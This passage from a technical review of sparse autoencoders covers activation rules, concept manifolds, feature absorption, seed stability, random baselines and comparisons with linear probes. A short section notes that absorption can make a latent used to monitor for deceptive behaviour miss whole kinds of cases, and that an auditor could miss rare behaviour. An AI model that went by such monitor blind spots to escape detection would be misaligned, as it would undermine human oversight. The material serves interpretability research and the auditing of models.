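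The Qwen team uses mostly familiar training settings. It gives the loss term for dead latents a weight of 1/32 and reports that almost no latents were dead at the end. It also filters out activations with extremely large norms, which were most common at the first token in Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-8B. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* notes that the team doesn't give the exact threshold, so users can't tell exactly which activations were excluded from training.

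The SAEs in the collection were trained on Alibaba's own pretraining data, so outsiders can't repeat the training. All except those for Qwen3.5-27B come from base models, which have not yet gone through the further training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) offers an alternative for people who study the assistant versions of Qwen3. Its SAEs were trained on public text and also cover the outputs of the attention and feedforward parts of each layer.

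## Which concepts a sparse autoencoder can separate

Two SAEs can reconstruct the same activations equally well and still have latents for different concepts. One cause is the activation rule, the function σ that sets most coefficients to zero. Each rule restricts the shape of the regions where a latent can be active. A latent represents a concept cleanly only if a region of that shape contains all the activations with the concept and no others. The other cause is the training loss, which can favour merging two concepts even when the rule could separate them.

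### The activation rule as a search for the nearest point

Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Projecting Assumptions*, describe SAE training as a bilevel problem, meaning one optimisation problem inside another. The outer problem is to choose the weights that minimise the squared error plus the sparsity penalty over all the training activations. The inner problem sets the coefficients for a single activation. The encoder computes a list of readings, v = W_enc(h − b_dec) + b_enc, and the rule replaces v with the nearest list in an allowed set S:

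a = the list π in S that minimises |π − v|²

Mathematicians call this step a projection onto S. For ReLU, S contains every list without negative entries. For TopK, S contains only those lists that have at most k nonzero entries. If v = (3.0, −1.0, 0.8), the nearest list in S is (3.0, 0, 0.8) under ReLU and (3.0, 0, 0) under TopK with k = 1.

JumpReLU combines two projections. The first, ReLU, turns v − 1 into (2.0, 0, 0) when every latent has a threshold of 1. The second, a step function, gives 1 for each reading above the threshold and 0 for the rest, which is the same as picking the nearest corner of a cube. Multiplying the step function's output by the threshold and adding ReLU's output gives (3.0, 0, 0).

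Sparse coding has only the outer problem, because it can give an activation whatever coefficients lower the loss. An SAE must also solve the inner problem, so the choice of S limits which concepts the SAE can learn, even with unlimited data.

### What each rule assumes

Hindupur and colleagues use the neuroscience term "receptive field" for the set of activations that make a latent active. Under ReLU, a latent with encoder row w is active when the dot product of w and the activation h, plus a constant, is above zero. Its receptive field is therefore a half-space, or everything on one side of a flat boundary. JumpReLU's threshold moves the boundary but keeps it flat, as does the fixed threshold that BatchTopK uses after training. Using any of these rules assumes that a flat boundary can separate the activations that contain a concept from all the others.

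Under TopK, a latent is active when its reading is among the k largest. Without the constant b_enc, doubling h − b_dec doubles every reading and leaves their order unchanged, so which latents are active depends only on the direction of h − b_dec. Each latent's receptive field is then a union of infinite pyramids with their tips at b_dec. TopK therefore assumes that concepts differ in direction and not just in length. It also assumes that every concept takes the same number of dimensions, because every activation gets k latents.

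| Rule | Receptive field of a latent | How concepts must differ | Latents per activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | half-space | a flat boundary separates them | varies |
| JumpReLU | half-space | a flat boundary separates them | varies |
| TopK | pyramids with a shared tip | they lie in different directions | always k |

Real networks seem to violate both kinds of assumption. Researchers have found a single direction that represents whether a statement is true, but the days of the week are represented as a circle, which takes two dimensions, and refusing a request seems to involve several. There is also evidence that some networks distinguish certain items by the length of a vector.

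### Clusters of different lengths and dimensions

Hindupur and colleagues tested the assumption about flat boundaries on six clusters of points in a plane, each standing for a concept. The clusters were 60 degrees apart and alternately at distances of 1 and 3 from the centre. A straight line can separate any far cluster from the rest. The near clusters lie inside the triangle formed by the far ones, whose sides are at least 1.5 from the centre. Any half-plane that contains a point inside a triangle also contains at least one of its corners. A ReLU latent therefore can't be active for a near cluster alone, although each cluster has its own direction.

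The results matched this geometry. Hindupur and colleagues scored latents by F1, which combines precision and recall and is 1 for a perfect detector. ReLU and JumpReLU latents reached 1 on a far cluster but no more than 0.5 on a near one. TopK latents scored rather poorly on both, although the best one isolated the far cluster well. Reconstruction error did not reveal these differences, since it was broadly similar for all the rules. Where TopK had lower error, at high L0, it had used two latents as ordinary coordinate axes for the whole plane.

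Another experiment used five clusters that spanned 6, 14, 30, 62 and 126 dimensions. TopK explained 80% of a cluster's variance only when k was larger than the cluster's dimension, so k = 8 was enough only for the smallest cluster. ReLU and JumpReLU used more latents for the larger clusters and passed 80% for nearly all of them. This is a good reason to avoid plain TopK if the concepts of interest probably differ a lot in dimension.

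### An encoder based on distance

Hindupur and colleagues also designed SpaDE, an encoder without these limits. Each latent has a prototype, which is a point in activation space, and its reading is −β times the squared distance from the activation to the prototype, where β is a learned scale. The allowed set S contains the lists whose entries are non-negative and add up to 1.

Suppose β = 1 and the squared distances to three prototypes are 0.1, 0.4 and 2.0. The readings are −0.1, −0.4 and −2.0, and the nearest allowed list is (0.65, 0.35, 0). If the second squared distance were 1.5, the list would be (1, 0, 0), so the number of active latents can vary. Each latent is active only around its own prototype, so it can pick out a near cluster without responding to the far ones. SpaDE's best latents had an F1 of 1 for both kinds of cluster.

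SpaDE also did well on two trained networks. In the first, a small transformer trained on an artificial grammar, the concepts were parts of speech. In the second, the image network DINOv2, they were ten classes of image. SpaDE had the best latents for every image class, including perfect ones for French horns and petrol pumps. In the grammar experiment, Hindupur and colleagues searched for the best sparsity settings for the other SAEs but reused SpaDE's settings from the artificial clusters, so the comparison was fair to the other SAEs.

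But the concepts in all four experiments are mutually exclusive. A word in the grammar has one part of speech, whereas an activation in a large language model usually contains many concepts at once. If each activation is the sum of a vector for one of 7 days and a vector for one of 10 colours, a dictionary of directions can rebuild all 70 combinations with 17 latents. Prototypes have to lie near real activations, so each one represents a combination such as "Tuesday and red", and covering every combination takes 70 prototypes.

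Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) prove a general version of this in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*. If the colours always add a vector of length at least δ, perpendicular to the days, then prototypes that fit the activations to within ε are all at least δ − ε from any day on its own. In their tests on Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, SpaDE explained about 62% of the variance, while every SAE that used directions explained at least 84%. SpaDE is therefore a poor general replacement for those SAEs on language models. Hindupur and colleagues offer it only as an example of how to fit an encoder to known geometry. Their main point is that different SAEs are not interchangeable, which doesn't depend on SpaDE.

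### Covering a circle with directions

A manifold is a curve, a surface or a higher-dimensional equivalent. A concept lies on a manifold if its values vary continuously and similar values have nearby activations, as with the time of the week or the hue of a colour.

The simplest case is a circle of radius 1. One number, the angle, gives a point's position, but rebuilding the point takes two perpendicular directions, with the cosine and sine of the angle as coefficients. These are negative on parts of the circle, and an SAE's coefficients can't be negative, so it needs at least three directions, for example 120 degrees apart, with up to two active at a time. This represents the circle exactly, but if the points on it stand for days of the week, no single latent means "Tuesday".

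Alternatively, the SAE can spread N directions evenly around the circle and use one at a time. For a point at an angle φ from the nearest direction, the best coefficient is cos φ, which leaves a remainder of length sin φ. The worst points are halfway between two directions, where φ = π/N, so

worst relative error = sin(π/N)

The table also gives the average share of variance that this leaves unexplained when the points are spread evenly around the circle.

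| Directions (N) | Worst relative error | Variance unexplained |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.71 | 18% |
| 8 | 0.38 | 5% |
| 16 | 0.20 | 1.3% |
| 32 | 0.10 | 0.3% |

Halving the error takes about twice as many latents for a circle and about four times as many for a surface such as a sphere. Eight latents already explain 95% of the variance for a circle, so a researcher would think the SAE had done well and label eight separate concepts without noticing that they form a circle. If the activations occupied only seven points, one per day of the week, seven latents would reconstruct them perfectly, and reconstruction error would be no reason to prefer the circle.

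### How trained SAEs represent manifolds

Bhalla and colleagues looked for manifolds in Llama 3.1 8B by filling templates such as "Today it's … degrees Fahrenheit outside" with different values. At layer 19, the activations for temperatures lay along a line, those for days around a circle, those for years along a helix and those for colours on a bowl-shaped surface. They then moved an activation along the temperature curve in small steps and recorded the probabilities of words from "freezing" to "burning". The probabilities changed smoothly, which is evidence that the model uses the curve.

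They distinguish three ways in which an SAE can represent a manifold. In capture, a small fixed group of latents reconstructs every point. In shattering, each latent covers its own stretch of the manifold, like the N directions above. In dilution, many overlapping latents are active at each point, and no small group can reconstruct the whole manifold.

They also prove that capture is guaranteed for a manifold spanning k dimensions if some k latents span the same dimensions, every pair of directions in the dictionary has an absolute cosine similarity below 1/(2k − 1), and the reconstruction error is low. The coefficients must also come from a separate search instead of the SAE's own encoder. For a circle, the similarity must be below 1/3, so eight evenly spaced directions don't meet the conditions, because neighbours have a similarity of 0.71.

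To see which of the three occurs in practice, Bhalla and colleagues first trained TopK SAEs on artificial activations, using 512 latents and values of k from 3 to 25. The activations were built from 48 known manifolds in 128 dimensions, including circles, spheres, helices and Möbius strips, with four present at a time. At low k, unrelated manifolds shared latents, and at high k, many redundant latents were active. The SAEs captured the manifolds best near k = 4, but four manifolds together take up about ten dimensions on average, so even then too few latents were active to reconstruct them exactly.

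On Llama, they trained five kinds of SAE: L1, JumpReLU, TopK, BatchTopK and Matryoshka. For each manifold, they chose latents one at a time, taking the most useful first, and measured how much of the manifold's variance the group explained. The explained variance kept rising well after the number of latents passed the number of dimensions the manifold takes, so dilution was the usual outcome. On the manifold of calendar years, most of the SAEs had latents for the last digit, active once every ten years, alongside latents that carried information about the decade. A label such as "years ending in 7" would accurately describe one of the last-digit latents but wouldn't show that the manifold is a helix.

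Individual latents matched poorly between SAEs, but their combined activity along a given manifold matched well. Bhalla and colleagues suggest that this could explain why SAEs trained on the same data often learn different latents, since there are many equally correct ways to cover a circle. They also suggest that adding a single latent to an activation often works badly because it moves the activation off the manifold. Both explanations are plausible, but neither rules out simpler faults in the SAEs.

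Researchers can try to find the groups after training an SAE. Comparing decoder directions doesn't work well, because latents that span a manifold together may be perpendicular. Bhalla and colleagues instead fitted an Ising model to the record of which latents were active. The model gives each pair of latents a coupling, adjusted for how often each is active and for the influence of other latents. Captured manifolds produce positive couplings and shattered ones produce negative couplings. The method found the groups for temperature, colour and political bias, and a new one for uncertainty in scientific measurements. A simpler measure, the probability that one latent is active given that another is, separated known groups about as clearly.

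Bhalla and colleagues consider such grouping unreliable because the couplings in dilution are a mix of positive and negative. They prefer methods that treat a manifold as the basic unit from the start. *Structuring Sparsity: Block-Sparse Featurizers Capture Visual Concept Manifolds* (June 2026) proposes one such method for images.

### Splitting and absorption

An SAE can also lack a latent for a concept that is a simple direction if one concept is a special case of another. In feature splitting, a narrow SAE has a latent for "maths", while a wider one has separate latents for "algebra" and "geometry" and none for maths in general. This can be harmless. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) found an SAE with one latent for words starting with a lowercase "l" and another for words starting with a capital "L". Combining the two gives a general detector.

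Absorption is harder to notice. The SAE keeps a latent for the general concept, but in some cases where the concept is present, a more specific latent activates instead. Suppose the parent concept "starts with S" has the direction (1, 0) and the child concept "short" has the direction (0, 1). The word "sun" then has the activation (1, 0), and the word "short" has (1, 1) because it also starts with S. The table compares a dictionary that keeps the two directions apart with one that merges the parent into the child.

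| | Separate directions | Merged direction |
|---|---|---|
| Dictionary | (1, 0) and (0, 1) | (1, 0) and (0.71, 0.71) |
| Coefficients for "sun" | 1 and 0 | 1 and 0 |
| Coefficients for "short" | 1 and 1 | 0 and 1.41 |
| Active latents for "short" | 2 | 1 |
| Sum of coefficients for "short" | 2 | 1.41 |
| Reconstruction error | 0 | 0 |

Merging cuts the number of active latents for the word "short" from two to one without worsening reconstruction. If 25% of words start with S and 5% are "short", the average number of active latents falls from 0.30 to 0.25 and the average L1 norm from 0.30 to 0.27. Both kinds of sparsity penalty are therefore lower for the dictionary in which the "starts with S" latent is inactive for "short".

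The merged dictionary has the same directions as the earlier happy cat example, where they were correct. In that example an animal could be happy without being a cat, but "short" always starts with S. The direction specific to "short" therefore never occurs without the first-letter direction, and the activations can't show whether the model stores the first letter separately or stores "short" as a single direction. To demonstrate absorption, a researcher also needs evidence that the model uses the first-letter part of "short" by itself.

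Chanin and colleagues first confirmed the effect in a setting where they knew the true concepts, using four perpendicular concepts and an SAE with four latents and an L1 penalty. When the concepts occurred independently, the SAE recovered all four. When one occurred only together with another, the SAE merged those two as shown in the table and recovered the other two.

They then studied published SAEs for Gemma 2 2B, using prompts that ask for the first letter of a word. In an SAE for layer 3, latent 6510 looked like a "starts with S" detector, with an F1 of 0.81. It was active for most words that start with S but not for "short", which activated latent 1085 instead. The direction of latent 1085 contained only about a fifth as much of the "starts with S" direction as that of latent 6510, but its coefficient was about five times as large, so it added a similar amount of the "starts with S"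 direction.

Setting latent 1085 to zero reduced the model's preference for the letter S far more than removing any other latent did. After the researchers took the "starts with S" part out of the latent's direction, removing the latent had no significant effect. This shows that the model was using the letter part of latent 1085 to answer, which the activations alone could not show.

To measure how common this is, Chanin and colleagues trained a linear classifier for each letter and looked at words that it classified correctly while all the letter's latents were inactive. They counted a case as absorption if removing one other latent had by far the largest effect on the answer and that latent's direction contained some of the letter's direction. Every SAE they tested showed absorption, including those for Llama 3.2 1B and Qwen2 0.5B. The rate is probably an underestimate, since it misses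 cases in which several latents together absorb the letter or the main latent is only weakly active. It also can't be measured after layer 17 of Gemma, because attention has already moved the information about the letter to a later position.

Absorption was more common in wider SAEs and at lower L0, so adding latents makes it worse. Raising L0 reduces absorption, but the letter latents were then active for more wrong words, even though they missed fewer correct ones. Matryoshka SAEs had a lower absorption rate in the earlier first-letter test, which suggests that their nested loss is a more direct remedy.

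Absorption is most serious when someone uses a latent to monitor for something, such as deceptive behaviour. Every passage that activates the latent may fit its label, but the latent may still miss an important kind of case. The best check is to train a linear classifier on labelled examples and read the cases where the classifier detects the concept but the latent is inactive.

### What an optimal dictionary can contain

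*How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (Dorrell, 2026) shows that a better training algorithm would not prevent absorption. The paper studies an idealised SAE that has an L1 penalty and always uses the best possible coefficients, so none of the results depend on a weak encoder. It derives conditions that the latents must satisfy if no small change to them could lower the loss.

For two latents that are both sometimes inactive, the condition is short. Let θ be the angle between their directions, a₂ the coefficient of latent 2 and m₂ its average over all activations. Then −cos θ must lie between the lowest and highest values of

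(a₂ − m₂) / m₂

that occur while latent 1 is inactive. Suppose that latent 2 is active with strength 1 in 5% of cases, independently of latent 1. Then m₂ is 0.05 and the values run from −1 to 19. Since −cos θ is never outside the range from −1 to 1, any angle is allowed.

Now let latent 1 be "dog" and latent 2 be "labrador". Whenever "dog" is inactive, "labrador" is inactive too, so the only value that occurs is −1. Cos θ must then be 1, so the two latents must have the same direction. A dictionary with separate latents for a parent and its child is therefore never optimal under this loss.

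Dictionary learning can avoid the problem by learning latents that don't activate together. In splitting, it learns a separate latent for each breed. In absorption, the "dog" latent activates only on dogs that have no latent of their own. In both cases, the general latent is missing because of the loss, so its absence doesn't show whether the model represents dogs in general.

An optimal dictionary can leave a missing concept in the remainder only if that concept varies enough while each latent is inactive. For example, if the dictionary contains "dog" but not "labrador", the optimal "dog" direction includes some of the labrador direction, even if the model stores the two at right angles. A larger sparsity penalty loosens this condition, so more concepts can stay in the remainder.

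The theory also explains some latents that are active unusually often. In a simplified case with one-dimensional data and a very small penalty, the SAE uses one latent for a quantity that is above its minimum less than half the time, and two latents with opposite directions for a quantity that is above it more often. Other researchers had found such pairs in SAEs for Gemma 2, with each latent active for 10–50% of tokens. Someone labelling these latents could easily mistake the two halves of one quantity for two concepts.

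Splitting also has no natural stopping point. If an activation uses two latents with different directions, a single latent in the activation's own direction gives the same reconstruction with a smaller L1 norm (1.41 rather than 2 in the table). With unlimited width, an L1 penalty therefore leads to the same extreme as k = 1, with one latent for every separate direction in which activations lie, measured from a central point. So the number of latents in a trained SAE is not an estimate of how many concepts the model has.

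Dorrell tested the condition for pairs on an SAE for GPT-2 small and found no violations among 3,700 frequently active latents on OpenWebText, the SAE's training data. There were also none on English Wikipedia, but some on French and German Wikipedia and on computer code. On French text, for instance, a latent for French loanwords was active whenever a certain grammatical latent was, which made the two a parent and child.

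This gives users an easy way to check whether an SAE suits a new kind of text. Passing the check doesn't show that the latents are the model's own concepts, because an SAE with absorption also passes. The conditions are necessary but not sufficient, and Dorrell tested them only on pairs and on samples of up to 100 latents.

### When the coefficients match the concepts

An SAE with the correct directions may still compute the wrong amounts. In *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025, published at ICLR 2026), Cui, Zhang and colleagues work out when this happens. They assume that each concept is present independently of the others, and that crowded concepts have directions with negative or zero dot products, such as opposite pairs or the corners of a polygon. Their SAE uses the same directions in its encoder and decoder, and has no bias or L1 penalty.

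For opposite pairs and polygons, they prove that the true directions minimise the SAE's reconstruction error. But recovery, as they define it, also requires each coefficient to equal the strength of its concept, and the coefficients generally don't. In one of their examples, three concepts have the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1) and the strengths 0.5, 1.0 and 0.8, which add up to the activation (0.5, 0.2). The SAE reconstructs this activation perfectly with the coefficients 0.5, 0.2 and 0, so the second concept, which is the strongest, appears weaker than the first, and the third appears to be absent.

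Cui and colleagues call these effects shrinking and vanishing. This shrinking happens because the two opposite concepts partly cancel in the activation itself. No penalty is involved, unlike in the shrinking described in the previous section.

Recovery becomes exact as the probability that any given concept is absent approaches 1. Almost every activation that isn't empty then contains a single concept, so concepts can't cancel each other. In this limit, if the SAE has as many latents as there are concepts, the only solution is the true directions, in any order. Published SAEs commonly use 50 or 100 active latents at each position, which suggests that language models are far from this limit.

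The theorem's limit on SAEs is partly due to superposition, which has already destroyed some of the information the SAE fails to recover. In the example, an activation of (0.5, 0.2) could equally well contain 0.2 of the second concept and none of the third. No method, and no later layer of the model, could distinguish these cases from this activation alone.

The theorem also assumes that concepts occur independently, so it doesn't cover parent and child concepts. It sets no limit on L0, but a low L0 can pull the learned directions away from the true ones.

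As a remedy, Cui and colleagues propose weighting the squared error so that entries of the activation that carry few concepts count for more than entries that carry many. Nobody knows in advance how many concepts an entry carries, so they use variance as a stand-in and give entries with higher variance more weight. On artificial data, the weighting brought the coefficients closer to the true strengths when many concepts were present at once. On Pythia-160M, a small open language model, it raised the average score for automatic labels from about 76% to 80%, with gains in all 12 layers.

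The gain is real but modest, and a label score measures how predictable a latent is, not whether it matches a concept in the model. The method also relies on the individual entries of an activation and their variance, neither of which reliably shows what the model uses. The reweighted loss is worth trying to get clearer labels, but it can't restore strengths that have cancelled out.

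## Testing a sparse autoencoder against baselines and known answers

An SAE can have the wrong directions even if it reconstructs activations well and its latents are easy to label. To check for this, researchers compare it with SAEs that have random parts, retrain it from a different starting point, run the same method on artificial data whose concepts they chose, and test it on practical tasks.

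### Dictionaries with random parts

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) compares ordinary SAEs with three restricted versions trained on the same data with the same settings. In the frozen-decoder version, the decoder directions keep their random starting values, and training changes only the encoder. In the frozen-encoder version, the encoder weights stay random, and training changes only the thresholds and the decoder. The soft-frozen version trains the decoder but keeps each direction's cosine similarity with its random starting value at 0.8 or higher. If high scores show that an SAE has found the model's concepts, the ordinary SAE should score much higher than all three.

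The table gives results for BatchTopK SAEs with 73,728 latents and an L0 of 160, trained on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. In the probing test, a classifier predicts a property of a text, such as its language or sentiment, from the one or five most useful latents. In the editing test, the researchers copy some latents from one word to another. For example, they try to change the model's answer for the country Paris is in to Japan while keeping French as its answer for the language spoken there.

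| SAE | Variance explained | Probing, 1 latent | Probing, 5 latents | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

The ordinary SAE and the soft-frozen one had similar average scores for their automatic labels, 0.90 and 0.88. Even with a frozen encoder, about 30% of the latents had labels that scored above 0.7, where guessing would score 0.5. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that good standard scores don't guarantee that an SAE has learned meaningful directions. One reason is that among tens of thousands of latents, a few will track almost any property by chance, and the probing test selects those few.

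The conclusion is right, but ordinary SAEs still did better than the random baselines in most comparisons. Across two models, three layers and two types of SAE, the ordinary SAE explained significantly more variance in all 30 comparisons. It was also significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons on probing and 20 of 30 on editing.

The closest competitor, the soft-frozen baseline, isn't very random either. Each of its directions can combine 0.8 of its random start with 0.6 of something learned, which gives it a cosine similarity of about 0.6 with a concept. Two random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of 0.02. With a stricter limit of 0.95, the learned part can be at most 0.31. The scores held up fairly well under that limit, at 0.64 for probing and 0.68 for editing, but the dictionary was still partly learned.

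We can learn little about either SAE from a tie on the editing test. The score averages how often the targeted fact changes and how often the other facts stay the same, so an edit that does nothing should score about 0.5. On Llama 3 8B, one frozen SAE explained none of the variance and did no better than chance at probing, but it scored 0.485 for editing, compared with 0.527 for the ordinary SAE.

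Korznikov and colleagues recommend training all three restricted versions alongside any new type of SAE, using several seeds where possible, and judging the gap between them and the full SAE separately on each measure. In their setup, each SAE took about 12 hours to train on one GPU, so the baselines add roughly a day and a half per seed. A clear gap shows that learning the directions improved the score beyond what fitting an encoder to random directions achieves, but it doesn't show that the learned directions are the model's concepts.

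### Models that have learned nothing

Another control is to train the SAE as usual, but on a language model with random weights. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) did this with Pythia models of many sizes in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. In many settings, the label and reconstruction scores were similar to those for the trained models.

Repeated patterns in the text can produce interpretable latents by themselves, even when the transformer is untrained. Each token's starting vector stays in the residual stream, so a latent can respond to the word "thanks" and get an excellent label although the model has learned nothing about gratitude.

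Comparing the kinds of concept that the labels describe is therefore more useful than comparing average label scores, which can hide such differences completely. If latents from the trained model respond to gratitude in many wordings, and latents from the random model respond only to single words, the difference must come from the model's training. Heap and colleagues recommend measuring how abstract the latents are, alongside routine comparisons with random models.

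### Retraining with a new seed

An SAE's random starting weights depend on a number called the seed. If training recovers the model's own set of concepts, the seed shouldn't matter much. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two TopK SAEs on the output of a feedforward layer in Pythia-160M. Both had 32,768 latents and processed the same 8 billion tokens in the same order.

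Since latents have no natural order, Paulo and Belrose used an algorithm that paired the latents of the two SAEs one-to-one to maximize their average similarity. They ran it once on the encoder rows and once on the decoder directions. They counted a latent as shared if it had the same partner both times, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. Only 42% of the latents were shared, and in a larger pair with 131,000 latents, trained on Llama 3 8B, 30% were shared. Even with nine SAEs for the Pythia layer, about 35% of the latents in a typical SAE had no match in any of the others.

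The overlap fell when the SAEs had more latents or a higher k, and rose with longer training. SAEs with an L1 penalty overlapped more than TopK SAEs, but that's a poor reason to go back to L1, because a method can give the same wrong result every time. Anyone comparing published SAEs should also check whether they used the same random seed. Paulo and Belrose learned from Google DeepMind that every SAE in Gemma Scope did, so matches between SAEs in that collection may overstate how stable the latents are.

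Many of the unshared latents looked meaningful. One was labeled "abbreviated country name in United States Supreme Court case citations", with a score of 0.87. The latent paired with it in the other SAE had a similarity to it of only 0.10 and responded to short groups of characters inside longer words. A single training run can evidently miss interpretable latents that another run would find.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, measured how often individual latents reappear across training runs. They trained 96 TopK SAEs on one layer of GPT-2, each with 16,384 latents. For each latent, they counted how many of the other 95 SAEs contained a direction with a similarity of at least 0.7. The average latent reappeared in about 75% of them, but few latents were near that average. Many reappeared in nearly every run, and a smaller group reappeared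 in almost none.

The stable latents, those that returned, were active at 0.44% of token positions on average, compared with 0.18% for the unstable ones. To allow for this, Gerasimov and colleagues removed four times as many unstable latents as stable ones. Removing the stable latents still worsened both the reconstruction and GPT-2's next-token predictions far more. Labels for unstable latents also mentioned a "substring" more often, in 39% of cases compared with 11% for stable latents.

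An unstable latent isn't always noise. The individual unstable directions changed between runs, but as a group they covered a similar region of the activation space each time. This fits Bhalla and colleagues' suggestion that SAEs find different but equally good ways to cover a manifold. In such cases the region may be real even though the individual latents and their labels are arbitrary.

Training an SAE with a few extra seeds is worthwhile because latents that recur across runs are better candidates for close study. They can also be combined into a new SAE. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the latents from several runs, removed near-duplicates and kept those most likely to reappear. After brief further training, the new SAE explained almost as much variance as an ordinary one. But recurrence can't rule out errors that lower the training loss. For example, a latent for "short" that has absorbed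 "starts with S" lowers the sparsity penalty whenever it forms, so it may well appear in every run.

### Artificial data with known concepts

*A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Tang, Saini and colleagues, 2025) tests SAEs with 16,000 latents on artificial data called the Linear Representation Bench. The data contain 1,000 concepts in 768 dimensions, and each concept is absent 99% of the time, so about ten are present at once. A concept counts as recovered if the similarity between its direction and some latent's encoder row is above 0.95.

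Tang and colleagues also tested a remedy called feature anchoring, which assumes the user already knows some of the concepts. An extra term in the loss pulls the encoder row and decoder direction of a few chosen latents towards the known directions of those concepts. The scores in the table cover only the other concepts.

| SAE | Concepts recovered | Recovered with anchoring |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0% | 0% |
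| JumpReLU | 0% | 0% |
| TopK | 84.9% | 87.6% |
| BatchTopK | 84.8% | 89.4% |
| Matryoshka | 83.7% | 87.3% |

The zeros for ReLU and JumpReLU call for some caution, because the test used the encoder rows, and testing the decoder directions would have been fairer. Even so, the average best match was 0.21 for ReLU and 0.24 for JumpReLU, far below the cutoff.

The theory in the paper explains how training can get stuck. Suppose two concepts have the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1) and never occur together. One latent is active for both, with a coefficient of 1, and adds (0.5, 0.5) to the reconstruction. The other latent is dead. Each concept then has a squared error of 0.5. Changing only the active latent's encoder row can't reduce the error. Changing only its direction can't either, because (0.5, 0.5) is already the best compromise between the two concepts. The correct solution has zero error,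 but small training steps don't move towards it while the second latent stays dead. This is another reason to use the loss term that revives dead latents.

Anchoring helped in the benchmark, but only by a few percentage points. The gains looked much larger for embeddings from CLIP, a model that represents images and text. When Tang and colleagues anchored 30 latents to the average embeddings of image classes, the share of classes recovered by a TopK SAE rose from 0% to 24%. However, these averages are only proxies for the true directions. Because the researchers didn't subtract the overall average, the class averages also include whatever is common to images in general, which may explain some of the improvement.

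Korznikov and colleagues made the problem much harder by packing 3,200 concepts into 100 dimensions, with 20 present on average. They gave the SAEs the correct width and L0. When all concepts were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them, while BatchTopK recovered 3 of the 3,200, even with a more lenient cutoff of 0.8. JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs also recovered almost none. Yet the SAEs that failed explained about 67% of the variance.

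When some concepts were far more common than others, as in real text, TopK recovered 43% and the other three only 7–9%. Almost all of the concepts they found were among the most common. An auditor using an SAE to look for rare behaviour could therefore examine every latent and still miss it.

In *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram*, Plascencia (2026) followed a fixed experimental plan to test the oldest type of SAE, which uses ReLU and an L1 penalty, on 256 concepts in 64 dimensions. Some concepts occurred only when a parent concept did, and the aim was to find when the SAEs recover such pairs and when they merge them. In 200 training runs over ten settings, no SAE recovered all the concepts, and no latent merged a pair. Reconstruction was nearly perfect, but the typical concept's best match had a similarity of only about 0.5–0.7.

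Doubling the training time for one setting raised the median similarity from 0.727 to 0.729. Another 3,300 runs covered all 165 planned settings, using the small random batches that are normal in practice. These also produced no full recoveries and no merges, although a third couldn't have succeeded because they had only 128 latents.

A user could have noticed a problem with these SAEs without knowing the true concepts. In the runs with 256 latents, between 29% and 48% of the latents were active at once, or about 75 to 123 latents in a 64-dimensional space. Only four to eight concepts were present on average. With so many latents active, an SAE can reconstruct almost anything without finding the right directions. The experiment is therefore strong evidence that low error can coexist with wrong directions, but weaker evidence about SAEs that are actually sparse.

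The three benchmarks differ in how crowded the space is, with about 1.3 concepts per dimension in Tang's data, 4 in Plascencia's and 32 in the data of Korznikov and colleagues. The ranking of methods also changes. BatchTopK does as well as TopK in the least crowded data and fails in the most crowded. TopK's advantage didn't carry over to Gemma either, where frozen versions of TopK stayed competitive. A user should therefore choose artificial data that resemble the intended application in L0, width and the spread of concept frequencies. Even then, success shows only that the method works if activations are sums of directions. Failure is more informative because these conditions suit the method.

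### Detecting and steering known concepts

Many users care more about whether an SAE helps them with a task than about whether it finds the true directions. For detecting a concept, the natural baseline is a linear probe, a linear classifier trained on the activations of labelled examples. A probe needs no dictionary and trains quickly.

*Stop Probing, Start Coding* compared SAEs with linear probes on eight text classification tasks, applying the same kind of classifier to the SAE's coefficients and to the raw activations. On Gemma 2 2B, a TopK SAE averaged 94.6% accuracy and the linear probe 95.6%, with the probe better on seven of the eight tasks. On the smaller Pythia-70M, both reached 92.2%. The differences are small, but an SAE that had already separated the concepts the classifier needed should have had an advantage.

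Steering means changing an activation so that the model's output shows more or less of a concept. In the best-known comparison, AxBench (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025), sparse autoencoders (SAEs) were not competitive with simple baselines at either steering or detecting concepts. The most effective way to steer was to ask for the concept in the prompt. One of the best ways to detect a concept was to subtract the average activation of passages without it from the average of passages with it. In March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team also published negative results for SAEs on practical tasks and made SAE research a lower priority.

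Given these results, someone who has a concept in mind and can collect examples of it should start with a probe for detection or a prompt for steering, and use an SAE only if it does better on held-out data. The results are weaker evidence against the claim that SAE latents correspond to something in the model. A latent could represent a real concept that differs slightly from the benchmark's, and a classifier trained on labels for the benchmark's concept would still outperform it.

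### New combinations of concepts

A good decomposition ought to beat a linear probe when two concepts always appear together in the labelled examples but can appear separately elsewhere. If every labelled example of "thanking" is also polite, a probe that relies partly on politeness will make mistakes when someone gives thanks in a rude complaint. A method that has separated the two concepts should still recognize the thanks.

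*Stop Probing, Start Coding* tested this with artificial data. In the simplest version, the training data pairs concept 1 with concept 2 and concept 2 with concept 3, while the test data pairs concept 1 with concept 3. A classifier must decide whether concept 1 is strong. When a separate search computed the coefficients using the true directions, the classifier was about 97% accurate on the new combinations, even with 10,000 concepts, so the activations contained enough information to solve the task.

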